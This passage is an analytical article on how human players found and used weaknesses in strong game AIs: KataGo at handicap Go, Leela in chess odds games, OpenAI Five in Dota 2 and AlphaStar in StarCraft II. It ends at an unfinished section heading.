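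Shin had five hours per game, plus 30 seconds of overtime. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, a consumer model from 2020. It had to stop computing during Shin's turns, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), so it lost a lot of computing time. The second game lasted about 290 minutes, and KataGo's 145 moves could have taken at most 48 minutes.

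Korea JoongAng Daily reports that KataGo could search 26,000 variations in 20 seconds, or 325 per second on each card. Informal estimates online run above 100,000, which would take about 1,250 per second on each card. The true number depends on which KataGo network the organisers used, so the estimate can't be narrowed further. Even the lower figure is about 200 times the 128 visits at which Wang and colleagues considered an older KataGo superhuman, so a lack of search is unlikely to explain the result.

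### Game 1

Shin planned to avoid fighting and protect his 18 points to the end. KataGo's second stone approached his upper-right corner from three spaces away, a move the Korean national team's coach said in television commentary that he had never seen. Shin thought the move lost about a point, but it made a month of preparation useless. According to Morse, Shin took it as a sign that KataGo was choosing moves to trick him and defended too much at first, then felt he had to attack to make up for it.

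The broadcast's estimate of Shin's winning chances began at 99%. It first slipped at move 76 and was in the 80s by move 90, according to NOWnews' *AI讓兩子照擊潰韓國棋王！開場勝率99％無用 賽後認第二手就嚇到*. Around move 103 Shin tried to cut off White's centre stones from those on the lower side. The stones escaped, and for the first time the estimate favoured KataGo, which went on to capture five black stones in the lower right. Shin resigned after 245 moves, 28.8 points behind. He had almost two hours left on the clock and said afterwards that he should have thought longer before attacking.

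The 99% estimate of Black's winning chances was too high for a person playing a stronger engine. Such estimates come from self-play, so the figure is roughly the chance that an engine would hold Black's lead. Professionals with the same lead win about one game in ten against FineArt.

### Game 2

In the second game, KataGo invaded Shin's lower-right corner early. Shin answered with a joseki, a standard sequence of moves that players have worked out in advance. He could have ended it sooner but chose a longer variation, which took 53 moves and settled about a quarter of the board. The players finished it in about five minutes, according to IBTimes Australia.

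Players regard the outcome of a joseki as roughly fair to both sides, so Shin kept most of his lead and KataGo had a quarter less of the board on which to catch up. Morse points out that people still go wrong in this sequence after years of study, but Shin had memorised the right replies from KataGo's own analysis. He could therefore play about 26 of his moves without having to work them out during the game. KataGo has no information about what its opponent has memorised, so it could not take this into account when it played into the sequence.

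He then departed from his plan and cut White's large central group in two with his 102nd move, although connecting his own stones would have been calmer. He told reporters that he checked his clock first and would not have cut if he had been short of time. Korea JoongAng Daily credits this move with securing his advantage. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘바둑’ 신진서, 현존 최강 ‘카타고’에 첫 공식 승리* puts the decisive cut at move 160, so the two newspapers may be describing different moments in one long fight.

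KataGo's counterattack reduced Shin's estimated chance of winning to 89%. When it complicated the centre further with moves 197 and 199, Shin gave up three stones there to settle the position. He won by 4.5 points after 290 moves, though at one stage he had thought he was losing.

### Game 3

KataGo opened the third game differently, and Shin spent 2 minutes 25 seconds on his first reply. In Kyunghyang Shinmun's *2분25초나 걸린 ‘신’의 첫수*, he explains that he knew a move that usually led to familiar games with a high chance of winning, but wanted to try a new path. The choice seems odd for someone trying to keep things simple, since KataGo could evaluate the new position better than he could, but he liked the result and kept the game quiet from then on.

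In the upper right he knowingly accepted a small loss to leave fewer complications, according to Segye Ilbo's *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*. From about move 80 he built a large area across the top and centre. He won by 11.5 points after 221 moves, and his estimated chances of winning never fell below 95%, or 99% by some accounts.

Shin gave back only about seven of his 18.5 points, roughly what Black gives White in compensation in an even game. Morse calls it absurd to conclude from this that Shin was close to playing KataGo on even terms. KataGo was choosing its moves from a losing position and Shin from a winning one, and neither would have played the same way in an even game.

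### Was it an exploit?

Protecting a lead with simple moves makes sense against any stronger opponent, so the general plan was not an exploit. But Shin did identify a weakness in KataGo, telling The Korea Times that "even when it is behind, it doesn't take desperate risks".

The engine's search assumes that the opponent will find good replies, so it counts a trap that loses two points against the right answer as a two-point mistake, even if most people would fall into it. AlphaGo collapsed in the game it lost to Lee Sedol, but KataGo considers the expected score as well as the chance of winning, so when it is losing, it still favors a small loss over a large one. It therefore keeps playing sound moves, which suit an opponent who is ahead and wants a quiet game.

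KataGo has an optional setting for this problem. Its developers trained it on games in which one side searched more than the other. With the setting on, KataGo plays as though its opponent searches less than it does, and chooses aggressive moves that such an opponent would probably answer wrongly. Morse believes the setting was off or turned down in Seoul, and that KataGo could have won the second game with it on. But he also says the strange move in game 1 would be extremely unlikely without the setting, and he has no explanation for the discrepancy.

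If Morse is right, the weakness Shin described comes partly from how the organisers set up KataGo. Morse has heard that the sponsors want to hold a match every year, and next year they may let KataGo think during its opponent's turns.

Shin also had to resist the pressure people feel when an engine ignores a weak group. They tend to assume it has a reply ready, as Yangcheng Evening News points out. Pelrine's attack depended on that assumption being wrong for rings. Shin did not use the ring weakness, and Morse thinks it would no longer have worked.

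Shin said he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. A player who wins only 30% of such games would still win at least two out of three about 22% of the time. Professionals win 10% against FineArt at a minute a move, and at that rate the chance is less than 3%, so Shin, with five hours on his clock, was probably doing better than they do. He also said that in an even game he would have to go back to his usual fighting style, because he could not win by defending.

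### Chess engines trained to play from behind

In chess, the stronger side gives a handicap by removing one of its pieces. For a long time, grandmasters did well against engines that started without a knight. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that the engine Komodo Dragon won 3, drew 8 and lost 10 games in three such matches. That was the best an engine had done against grandmasters with 15 minutes each and 10 seconds added per move.

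Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine related to the Go program Leela Zero. Its developers first improved on this with a setting called contempt, which makes the engine assume its opponent is weaker. They then trained networks on games in which Leela started a knight down against an engine that imitated strong human play. KataGo's handicap setting instead models the opponent as a copy of KataGo that searches less, which may predict human mistakes less well.

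The last step was to change the search. Leela's bots played better at odds as they searched more, but only up to a point, after which they began to play like an ordinary engine. Suppose a trap wins unless the opponent finds one reply. In the first few visits the search tries that reply 40% of the time, so the trap scores 0.6. As the visits add up, the search tries the reply more often and the score falls towards zero. *Search-contempt* (2025) describes a method that fixes the proportions of the opponent's replies after a set number of visits. The trap keeps its score of 0.6, while the engine goes on searching its own moves more deeply. The change gained the bots about 150 Elo points against people online.

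Grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who hosts the bots on his home computers, defended this kind of choice in the forum thread *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024). In one position, Black could either give up a rook or allow a checkmate that White could force only with a sacrifice. Kaufman argued that giving up the rook was like resigning, whereas even a grandmaster might miss the checkmate. According to Shin, KataGo does not take this sort of risk.

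### What chess players can still hold

| Opponent | Leela's handicap | Time control | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksandr Lenderman, 2024 | Knight | 15 minutes | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | Knight | Blitz | Won 14–2 |
| Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | Rook | Blitz | Won 9½–4½ |
| Players in Jerusalem, 2025 | Rook | 90 minutes | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Jeffery Xiong, 2026 | Queen for a knight | Blitz | Lost 14–20 |

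Nakamura had beaten Rybka in 2008 by blocking the position, but Kaufman says in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that he expected the rook to help him more than it did. Nakamura lost even though he had White in eight of the 14 games.

The Jerusalem event is the best test of whether people can hold a lead when they have time to think. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that Leela scored like a player rated 2321 against rook-odds opponents with an average rating of 2166. In blitz at the same odds against top-50 grandmasters, it had scored like one rated 2909. The opponents differed, but the two figures suggest that the extra time gave the humans about 600 rating points. Shin's five hours may have helped him just as much.

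In all five human wins in Jerusalem, the player simplified into a winning endgame and had an accuracy score of at least 97%. The developers now estimate that in a slow game, Leela would be evenly matched with a grandmaster rated around 2600 at knight odds, and with an international master rated around 2400 at rook odds. These handicaps have grown largely because the developers taught Leela to play from behind. The handicap an engine can give therefore depends on how well it creates problems for a weaker opponent as well as on its strength in even games.

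Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could outscore the bot over 30 consecutive queen-for-knight games. Grandmasters and international masters played more than 400 games at the slowest time limit he allowed, but only Xiong succeeded. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes how the bot often steered for closed positions, in which its opponents could hardly make progress without giving material back. People once closed the position against engines so that the search would miss their slow plans, but here closed positions protect the engine. Xiong said that playing many very fast games against the queen-odds bot had helped him.

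Some players have found exploits. Leela often allows an early draw by repetition when it is far behind, so a player satisfied with a draw can often get one. *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* describes a way to win found by ArnieChipmunk, a player on the chess site Lichess. The knight-odds bot follows ordinary opening theory even in sharp lines where the missing knight matters. ArnieChipmunk waited for a game in which it allowed an 18th-century countergambit that experts consider bad when White has all its pieces. The bot went into a line with a rook sacrifice by the 19th-century master Paul Morphy. The first few attempts failed, and in the game ArnieChipmunk won, an endgame with three extra passed pawns still took dozens of moves.

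## Beating OpenAI's Dota 2 bots

ArnieChipmunk could keep playing the Leela bot until the gambit worked, but people who wanted to beat OpenAI's bots at the video game Dota 2 had only a few days, first at a public event in 2017 and then online in April 2019. At the online event, more than 3,000 teams looked for weaknesses at once, which made up for the short time.

In Dota 2, two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls one hero. Three paths called lanes connect the bases, with defensive towers along each. Computer-run soldiers called creeps regularly leave both bases in groups and march down the lanes, attacking any enemy they meet. Players earn gold and experience by killing creeps and enemy heroes, and use them to buy items and strengthen their own hero. Each team sees only what is near its own units and buildings. A dead hero returns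 after a wait, or at once if the player pays for a "buyback". A team wins by destroying the other side's main building, the Ancient, usually after about 45 minutes.

### One against one in 2017

OpenAI started with one-on-one matches, a format that some tournaments use. A player wins by killing the opponent's hero twice or by destroying a tower. The bot learned mostly through self-play, though the developers gave it a list of a few dozen item sets it could buy.

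According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), the bot barely won its first game against a semi-professional tester on 8 July. Between 7 and 11 August it won 26 of 27 games against six current or former professionals. Among them was Sumail, a top one-on-one player, who lost 6–0 and called the bot unbeatable.

Sumail then played the previous day's version and won two games out of three. That version had beaten another leading professional, Arteezy, 10–0. Sumail may have learned something from his six games against the newer bot, but three games are too few to tell.

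### Pajkatt's magic wand

The bot lost only one of those 27 games, to Pajkatt, a professional who bought a magic wand unusually early. A magic wand gains a charge when an enemy casts a spell nearby, and its owner can use the charges to recover health. Pajkatt lured the bot into attacking him, then healed himself with the wand and with faerie fires, another healing item.

The bot was normally very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never faced an early wand. Suppose the bot can deal 500 damage before it dies and its opponent has 450 health, so attacking is correct. If the opponent can use a wand to restore 150 health during the fight, the same attack loses.

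OpenAI added Pajkatt's items to the training list, and the bot kept playing against itself. Three days later, Sumail noticed that the bot was casting its main spell, the raze, from where he couldn't see it. The wand gains no charge from a spell cast out of sight, which the developers had not known. By then, Pajkatt's plan would probably have worked much less well.

Bots could also learn to bait through self-play. On the Wednesday of that week, the newest bot kept losing a lot of health at the start of the game, and the developers considered going back to an older one. The health loss turned out to be a bait that tempted the bot's copies into attacking too eagerly. With more self-play, the copies learned to counter it. For that day's match against Arteezy, the developers used Monday's bot for the opening and the new one for the rest, and finished combining the two twenty minutes before he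 arrived.

### Three exploits from a thousand games

OpenAI also set up the bot at The International, the yearly Dota 2 championship, and let people try to beat it by any means. People played more than 1,000 games against it, and OpenAI sorted the successful exploits into three types.

Creep pulling needed the least fighting. The player walked past the bot's outer towers to the place where its creeps appear and got a new group to chase him instead of going down the lane. He led them around the map and came back for each new group until dozens were following him. With few creeps left to defend the lane, the bot's tower gradually wore down and fell. The player had to know where and when the creeps appear and keep ahead of them, but he didn't have to outfight the bot. A human opponent would probably have come after him.

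Another plan was to buy two items at the start, an orb of venom, which slows enemies the player hits, and a wind lace, which makes the player faster. With both, a player could chase the bot down and kill it early. To win, the player then had to use the lead in gold and experience to kill the bot again. The plan required ordinary skill in chasing and a fair amount of skill in keeping an advantage.

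The last method was to kill the bot at the very start of the game by hitting it with three to five razes in a short time. A raze strikes at a fixed distance in front of the hero, so the player has to stand at the right range and face the right way while the bot moves and fights back. OpenAI says this took a lot of skill. Several players rated between 6,000 and 7,000 managed it, when 58% of players were rated below 3,000.

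The first two plans are true exploits, since they depended on odd situations the bot had not learned to handle. Landing a run of difficult razes is closer to ordinary strong play, although the bot may have been unusually vulnerable to it. OpenAI doesn't say how many games people won or how often each method failed. Some tricks failed. The player SirActionSlacks, for example, tried to distract the bot with a rush of couriers, the units that carry items to heroes, and lost.

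Winning in a normal way took longer. *Open AI Five* (Kollortz, 2019), a set of student seminar slides, dates the first such win by a professional to 7 September, about a month after Sumail's defeat.

OpenAI thought it could fix all three problems the way it had fixed the one Pajkatt exposed, by adding the situations to training. It did not expect this to be enough for five-on-five games, where strange situations are normal.

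### Losing a long game in 2018

The five-player system, OpenAI Five, used five copies of one network, each controlling a hero. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) reports that early in training it looked for large group fights rather than saving up gold for later. If it won them, it could finish a game in under 20 minutes, but if its opponents avoided early fights, it fell behind and could not recover. Those losses often took more than 45 minutes.

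In early August 2018, OpenAI Five won two of three games against a team of very good players. PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* quotes the view that nobody could beat the bots "mechanically", by speed and precision, and that a team would have to use items and the hidden parts of the map in unexpected ways.

Later that month the bots played two games at The International and lost both. The Brazilian team paiN Gaming beat them in 51 minutes, and a group of Chinese star players beat them in 45. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), the bots had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each game. In the second game, according to The Register (2018), the teams were about level after 23 minutes. The bots lost two towers while fighting Roshan, a monster that drops a valuable item, and the human players then built up a large lead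 in gold and won the later fights.

The Wire's *Dota Redux AI Played Complex Video Game Against Human Pros and Lost* says that the bots tended to stay together even when they didn't need to. That left much of the map unguarded, and the human players attacked there. The bots coordinated extremely well whenever all five had a reason to fight together.

OpenAI had also changed the rules six days earlier. Until then, each hero had its own courier that could not die, so healing items kept arriving and the bots could attack almost without a break. At The International each team had one courier, which the enemy could kill. The Wire thought the bots were not ready for this, but OpenAI did not blame the change for the losses. It said the bots needed more training, some bug fixes, and less hand-written logic.

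These wins are weak evidence of an exploit, because both human teams were much stronger than the one that had lost earlier in August and may simply have played better. But the games pointed to a plan that later players would use, which was to get past the early fights and spread out.

### OG's attempt to split the bots up

By April 2019 OpenAI Five had played the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota 2 against itself. On 13 April it beat OG, the reigning champions of The International, 2–0. It had already won 2–0 in private against three other professional teams, so its published record against professionals since its 2018 losses was 8–0.

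Berner and colleagues call the bots' performance superhuman, but eight wins in a row only establish a win rate of at least about 69% with 95% confidence. The bots could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and the rules left out items that let a player control several units at once. Professionals had little reason to practise this restricted version.

According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*, OG planned to exploit the bots, expecting them to have trouble with early ambushes and unpredictable play. One player took Riki, a hero who can turn invisible. Another used the hero Viper for "creep cutting", which means killing enemy creeps behind the front line before they can join an attack. The first game was close for a while, but the bots kept winning team fights once they began forcing them.

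Johan "N0tail" Sundstein of OG said his team had thought they could still take the fight. "We just had to split them up and exploit their flaws," he told reporters, according to The Register (2019). In a Reddit thread that day, gwern, a writer on machine learning, noted that OG lost towers within about ten minutes in the second game.

Dotabuff's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI* (2019) credits the bots' win mostly to correct split-second decisions in fights about which enemy to attack, when to cast a spell, and how long a hero could survive. From about level nine, the bots also bought dead heroes back immediately, so they could nearly always fight as a full team.

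Reaction speed was a smaller part of the bots' advantage. The bots took 217 milliseconds on average to respond to an event, compared with roughly 250 for a person reacting to something visible. But they received all the visible information on the map at once, while a person has to look around for it. An OpenAI team member who answered questions on Reddit as nadipity thought the bigger difference was that the bots were never surprised. When a person and a bot raced for something that both expected, the person almost always won.

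After the match an interviewer asked N0tail whether OG could win at least one game in five. He said they could, and that after 50 games they would be winning very reliably. Alex Irpan, who quoted the exchange on his blog, expected a member of the public to find a simple trick that the bots couldn't handle. Gwern was less sure, because OG had never got far enough ahead to show whether the bots still played badly in long games.

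### The Arena in numbers

OpenAI opened its OpenAI Five bots to everyone from the evening of 18 April to midnight on 21 April 2019, in an event called the Arena. OpenAI (2019) said it had known people could exploit its one-against-one bot and wanted to find out whether they could also exploit OpenAI Five. It did not change the bots during the event.

Berner and colleagues report that 3,193 teams played 7,257 games against the bots. The bots won 7,215 of them, or 99.4%, and 29 teams won the other 42. The bots' wins include 3,140 games that people abandoned, some of them right after the two sides had chosen their heroes.

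Excluding abandoned games, the bots won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* pairs the 4,075 wins with the 99.4% rate, which counts abandoned games as wins. Teams probably abandoned mostly games they were losing, although Berner and colleagues think a few left for technical or personal reasons.

The first human win came after 459 games and a little over six hours, when Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, beat the bots. According to VICE's *‘We Will Win:’ OpenAI’s ‘Dota 2’ Team Is Crushing Humans Online*, the game took around 45 minutes, and Alpha Red made 34 kills to the bots' 24.

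Players used Reddit and Discord to share what they learned. According to VICE, they concluded from a game by the Swedish player Wagamama that the bots handled attacks on several lanes badly and never destroyed their own failing towers to keep the enemy from collecting the full reward.

It isn't clear that this made people win more often. When VICE published its report, the bots had won 1,923 games and lost nine, including one under investigation because a single player seemed to have won it in seven minutes. Counting the disputed game, people had won 0.47% of games. They won 33 of the remaining 5,325, or 0.62%, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size.

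Teams played only 2.3 games on average, so most hardly had time to learn anything. GamesBeat reports that the teams with at least one win won 24% of their games. If that figure covers all their games together, these 29 teams played about 175 games, or six each. They may have won because they practised more, or they may have kept playing because they were good enough to have a chance. They were certainly strong, as the 115 players who beat the bots had an average rating of 6,500, and 63% of them held Immortal, the game's highest rank.

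### How one team won ten games

One team won ten times, almost a quarter of all human wins. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) adds that three other teams won three games in a row. Those numbers can't all be right, because they leave only 23 wins for the 25 other teams that won at least once. Even so, most of the winning teams must have won only once.

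According to ONE Esports, the ten-win team's main tactic was split pushing, which means attacking in different lanes instead of moving as a group. The players avoided five-against-five fights, where the bots had the advantage. If the bots came to one lane together, the player there could retreat while teammates attacked towers elsewhere.

Split pushing leaves a team's own buildings poorly defended, so the players also cut creeps, killing the bots' creeps before they came near the buildings. Dota 2's backdoor protection rule makes buildings much harder to damage when the attackers have no creeps with them, so the players could leave a building almost undefended and still expect it to hold for some time. Their own creeps could advance down the lanes that the bots had left.

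Invisibility made the attacks safer. A player could hit a building, turn invisible when the bots arrived, and escape. The bots had not properly learned to counter this.

To finish the game, the players bought items that do extra damage to buildings. The bots reacted too slowly when their Ancient was exposed, so the players could win with a few seconds of heavy damage even if the bots had won every fight.

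OG had used some of the same tactics, including an invisible hero and creep cutting, but they kept ending up in team fights that suited the bots. They also had only two games to learn from.

The plan requires five people to keep track of where the bots are, retreat in time, and resist joining fights that look winnable, perhaps for most of an hour, but nobody has to react faster than the bots. A Reddit commenter in gwern's thread had pointed out that the 17 available heroes did not include those best suited to split pushing, so the team had to use others.

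ONE Esports says the ten wins came in a row, while Engadget and GamesBeat report ten wins without saying they were consecutive. None of the three says how many games the team lost, so its success rate and how much luck was involved are uncertain.

### Hand-written parts and learned parts

Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, told VICE that people won by using every weakness in the bots, building up resources gradually, and never giving the bots a fair fight. He said some of the weaknesses came from the few parts the developers had written by hand. He added on Twitter that training would not change those parts, but that the bots could still learn about many other things, such as invisibility.

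The Reddit session and the paper by Berner and colleagues show which parts were which.

| Part of the game | How the bots handled it | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Items and the order of abilities | Mostly hand-written | Little adjustment to the opponent |
| Buying wards and healing items | Hand-written | Items arrived that a hero had no use for |
| Placing wards | Learned | Sometimes four in the same spot |
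| Moving, grouping and fighting | Learned | Too little defence against split pushing |
| Some area spells | Missing from the network's input | Heroes walked into them |

Wards are items that let a team see part of the map. The developers suspected that the bots sometimes dropped several in one place to make room for better items. One developer said the bots' warding was much worse than expected, and he was unsure whether warding was hard to learn or the developers had made a mistake.

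The sniper hero's Shrapnel spell damages everyone in an area, but the bots' input didn't include where that area was, so they walked in, took damage, and left. They also detected the wall created by the Fissure spell only when it blocked their way. More training would not fully make up for the missing information. The developers would have to add it to the input.

Invisibility may belong in more than one row. Players normally buy consumable items to reveal invisible heroes, and hand-written rules controlled how the bots bought such items. So even if Brockman was right that the bots could learn to deal with invisible heroes, those rules might have limited how well they did it.

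Some hand-written rules were there for practical reasons. For example, the bots had learned to move items in and out of their backpacks about as well as the rule did, but the developers removed the learned version shortly before the OG match because training had become unstable and they suspected recent additions.

The bots learned their weakness against split pushing, which was probably their most important one. One developer, asked about their habit of attacking as a group of five, replied that they had other strategies too. He also thought the bots underrated the group attack against people, because in self-play they had only faced opponents who defended against it as well as they did. Berner and colleagues report that the final bots, unlike the early ones, could avoid fights and collect resources when they were behind. This was still not enough against opponents who refused to fight at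 all.

### Brockman's claim that nobody found an easy exploit

When the Arena closed, Brockman said that the Dota 2 community had catalogued every weakness in the bots, but that "no one was able to find the kinds of easy-to-execute exploits" that hand-written game bots suffer from. GamesBeat reported his remarks along with figures for repeat winners.

The results mostly support the claim that OpenAI Five was not easy to exploit. Only 29 teams beat it, their players were far above average, and most of those teams couldn't win again. The 2017 bot was easier to exploit because the methods that beat it were simpler, and players well below professional level could have used at least two of them.

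During the event, Brockman asked whether top teams could learn to beat the bots consistently and whether people could find exploits that would let low-ranked teams win. The ten-win team's results suggest that at least one team could learn to beat them consistently. The second question stayed open because the event lasted only 78 hours, and weaker players need time to copy a method after good players have worked it out. A player who learned about split pushing on the Sunday had one evening left to practise it with four teammates.

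OpenAI then retired the bots, partly because each update to Dota 2 would have required more training. In May and June 2019 it trained a new version from scratch, which won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. The new version also learned through self-play, so it may have had the same trouble with opponents who spread out and would not fight, but the public had no way to test it.

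## Beating AlphaStar at StarCraft II

People had about three days to practise against OpenAI Five. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, was even harder to practise against, because when it played the public in 2019, its opponents did not know which of their games were against it.

StarCraft II is a strategy game made by Blizzard Entertainment, usually played one against one. Each player starts with a small base and a few workers, who gather resources to spend on more workers, buildings, new technology and an army. A player wins by destroying all the opponent's buildings. Both players act at the same time, and a game lasts about ten minutes. Each player picks one of three races with different units, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, and most professionals specialise in one.

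Players see only what is near their own units and buildings, so they must send units out to scout. The screen also shows only part of the map at a time, and players move this view, called the camera, to look elsewhere. Professionals average several hundred commands a minute, a speed usually measured in actions per minute (APM).

### Ten losses in December 2018

AlphaStar's network first learned to imitate recorded human games. DeepMind then had many versions of it play one another for 14 days in a "league". According to DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), each version played up to 200 years' worth of games. At this stage AlphaStar played only Protoss against Protoss, on a single map.

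On 12 December 2018, AlphaStar beat the professional Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0. TLO normally plays Zerg, and Synced's *GG! DeepMind Struts Its StarCraft Strength; Humans Strike Back* (2019) reports that he prepared with about a hundred games as Protoss and rated his level as "not pro". A week later it also beat his teammate Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, one of the ten or so strongest Protoss players, 5–0. DeepMind kept both results secret until a live broadcast on 24 January 2019.

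Neither player could carry much of what he learned from one game to the next. DeepMind picked five versions from the league for each match, and the player met a different one in every game, which might not have the previous one's bad habits. MaNa said afterwards that he had realised how much his play relied on forcing mistakes and exploiting human reactions.

DeepMind attributed AlphaStar's wins to better decisions, noting that it averaged 277 actions per minute (APM) against MaNa's 390. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, went through the replays and thinks speed probably decided the match, though he found this harder to establish than he had expected. MaNa's fastest moments came early in the game, when he was switching his selection back and forth between his workers and his main building, which did very little. AlphaStar's came in battle, where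 it needed bursts of almost 500 APM or more to win each game. Korzekwa found no clear case of a professional fighting at that speed. AlphaStar could also see every visible part of the map at once, without using a camera.

### The game MaNa won

For the live broadcast, MaNa played one more game, against a new version of AlphaStar that had to move a camera as a person does. AlphaStar built many Stalkers, which are mobile, ranged Protoss units. According to a report on the StarCraft site TL.net, *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), MaNa scouted carefully and beat them with an army of Immortals, which are slower and heavier.

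MaNa needed time to build that army, and he got it by harassing AlphaStar, making small raids to do damage and force a response. AlphaStar's army turned back each time. A strong human player would normally leave a few units behind to handle the raiders and keep the rest moving. The commentator Artosis noticed the pattern during the game and said that MaNa could gain an advantage if he could "continue to lure AlphaStar back". MaNa also tracked AlphaStar's army with an observer, a scouting unit that most units cannot see.

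If AlphaStar's army needs 40 seconds to cross the map and turns back halfway, each raid wastes 40 seconds of its time, 20 going out and 20 coming back, and six raids waste four minutes. The raiders need to do very little damage for this to help MaNa, because the rest of his army can grow without having to fight. According to Synced, the pressure also slowed AlphaStar's economy, and AlphaStar repeated the mistake until MaNa attacked and won.

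MaNa found AlphaStar's weakness during the game, without a copy of the program to practise on, and did not need unusual speed to exploit it. Although a single win can be luck, AlphaStar made the same mistake several times in that game, so the weakness was probably real, at least in that version.

### Whether the camera explains the loss

The version that lost had to use the camera, unlike the December versions, and had trained for seven days instead of their 14. Korzekwa considers three explanations for the loss: the version handled the camera badly, it had not trained enough, or all the versions had weaknesses of this kind and MaNa had finally found one. He suspects mainly the first two.

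The camera explanation is supported by how this AlphaStar played, since it seemed to split its army less readily and to deal less well with events on opposite sides of the map. Unlike the earlier versions, it had to keep track of places it was not looking at. Later experiments also show that the camera weakens play. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) compared networks that had learned only from human games. The network without a camera beat one of the game's strongest built-in opponents 96% of the time, compared with 87% for the network with one.

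The case that the camera version MaNa beat had too little training is weaker. Korzekwa points out that the versions TLO faced had trained for about as long, and that they lost 94% of their training games against the versions MaNa faced in December, a gap of about 480 Elo points. But the camera version trained against a league that was already strong, so it probably learned more in its seven days. DeepMind rated it above 7,000 on its internal scale, almost level with a new version that had no camera.

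That rating came from games against other versions of AlphaStar. If few of them kept raiding the way MaNa did, a version that handled raids badly could still have a very high rating. For the same reason, the third explanation is hard to rule out. The December versions may have had the same weakness, and five games, each against a different version, may have been too few for MaNa to find it.

### Training programs to find the weaknesses first

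DeepMind then trained a new AlphaStar that could play all three races, this time building a search for exploits into the training. The league had one main agent for each race, which trained to beat all opponents, and nine "exploiters". Three exploiters played only against the main agents to find ways to beat them, much like the trained adversaries in Go. The other six looked for weaknesses that the whole league shared.

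Every so often, DeepMind added a frozen copy of an exploiter to the league, and the main agents had to learn to beat it. They spent half of their games on past opponents, which the training system chose mostly by how hard they were to beat. If an agent beats an opponent with probability x, that opponent's weight is

(1 − x)^p

where p is a positive constant. With p = 2, an opponent that the agent beats 90% of the time has a weight of 0.01, and one that it beats half the time has a weight of 0.25, so the agent meets the second one 25 times as often. If it chose opponents evenly, a single effective exploit could get lost among hundreds of easy wins.

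In a smaller experiment, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating by 284 Elo points. This is good evidence that the method removed some weaknesses, but the test opponents were all programs. An exploiter helps the main agents against people only if it finds the kind of plan a person would try.

### Anonymous games on the public ladder

In July 2019 Blizzard announced that AlphaStar would play on the European ladder, the public ranking system that pairs players of similar strength. Players could opt in, and most did. AlphaStar used anonymous accounts.

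DeepMind had tightened the limits on AlphaStar with advice from professional players. AlphaStar saw the game through a movable camera view and could carry out at most 22 actions in any five seconds. It took about 110 milliseconds to act on what it saw, and it chose in advance when to look again. The wait between looks averaged 370 milliseconds but could last several seconds, so it sometimes reacted late to a surprise.

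The final version played 30 games with each race. The last column below gives the chance that TLO, whose ladder rating averaged 6,336 over his latest 200 games, would beat it. The column uses the formula Blizzard gave DeepMind, in which a player's chance of winning is Φ(d/568), where d is the player's lead in rating points and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| AlphaStar's race | Rating | AlphaStar's wins | People's wins | TLO's expected win rate |
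|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 25 | 5 | 54% |
| Terran | 6,048 | 18 | 12 | 69% |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 18 | 12 | 81% |

Vinyals and colleagues report that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 active players on the European server. Its three versions, one for each race, all reached Grandmaster, the league for the top 200 players in a region. It was still not superhuman, since a professional like TLO would have been the favourite against all three.

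People won 29 of the 90 games, or 32%. The ladder pairs players with others near their own level, so a strong player could have won with ordinary good play, without an exploit.

### Why ladder players could hardly learn an exploit

Blizzard explained the secrecy in *DeepMind Research on Ladder*, a list of questions and answers for players. DeepMind wanted to see how AlphaStar did against people using their usual mix of strategies. Many would presumably have tried tricks if they had known they were playing AlphaStar. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not directly measure how easily people could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly.

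AlphaStar didn't learn from its ladder games, so in principle people could have practised against it as they would against any program that doesn't change. But it played only about 360 ladder games, split among nine networks, one for each combination of three training stages and three races. Even if all 90 games of the final stage had been against the region's 200 Grandmasters, fewer than half of those players could have faced it. Somebody who met AlphaStar twice could easily have played a different network the second time.

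Players identified AlphaStar after 50 games of the middle stage, so DeepMind stopped that test while AlphaStar's rating was still rising and spread its games over several accounts in the final stage.

Players who recognised AlphaStar seem to have done so mostly after the game, from replays. Lowko, a Dutch streamer, noticed during a game that his opponent was behaving strangely. It flew its buildings into the air when it had clearly lost, and dropped workers into his base to fight. He won, then saw in the replay that his opponent had never used control groups, the hotkeys that select a set of units instantly. According to Korzekwa, nobody seems to play at a high level without them. Lowko could be fairly sure only after the game, when he had no way to request another.

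DeepMind published the replays of all AlphaStar's ladder games, so people could study its habits. It also released an outline of the code and a description of the network, but the paper does not list the trained agents among the published material, so a player who spotted a mistake in a replay could not test it against them.

### Serral's five games at BlizzCon

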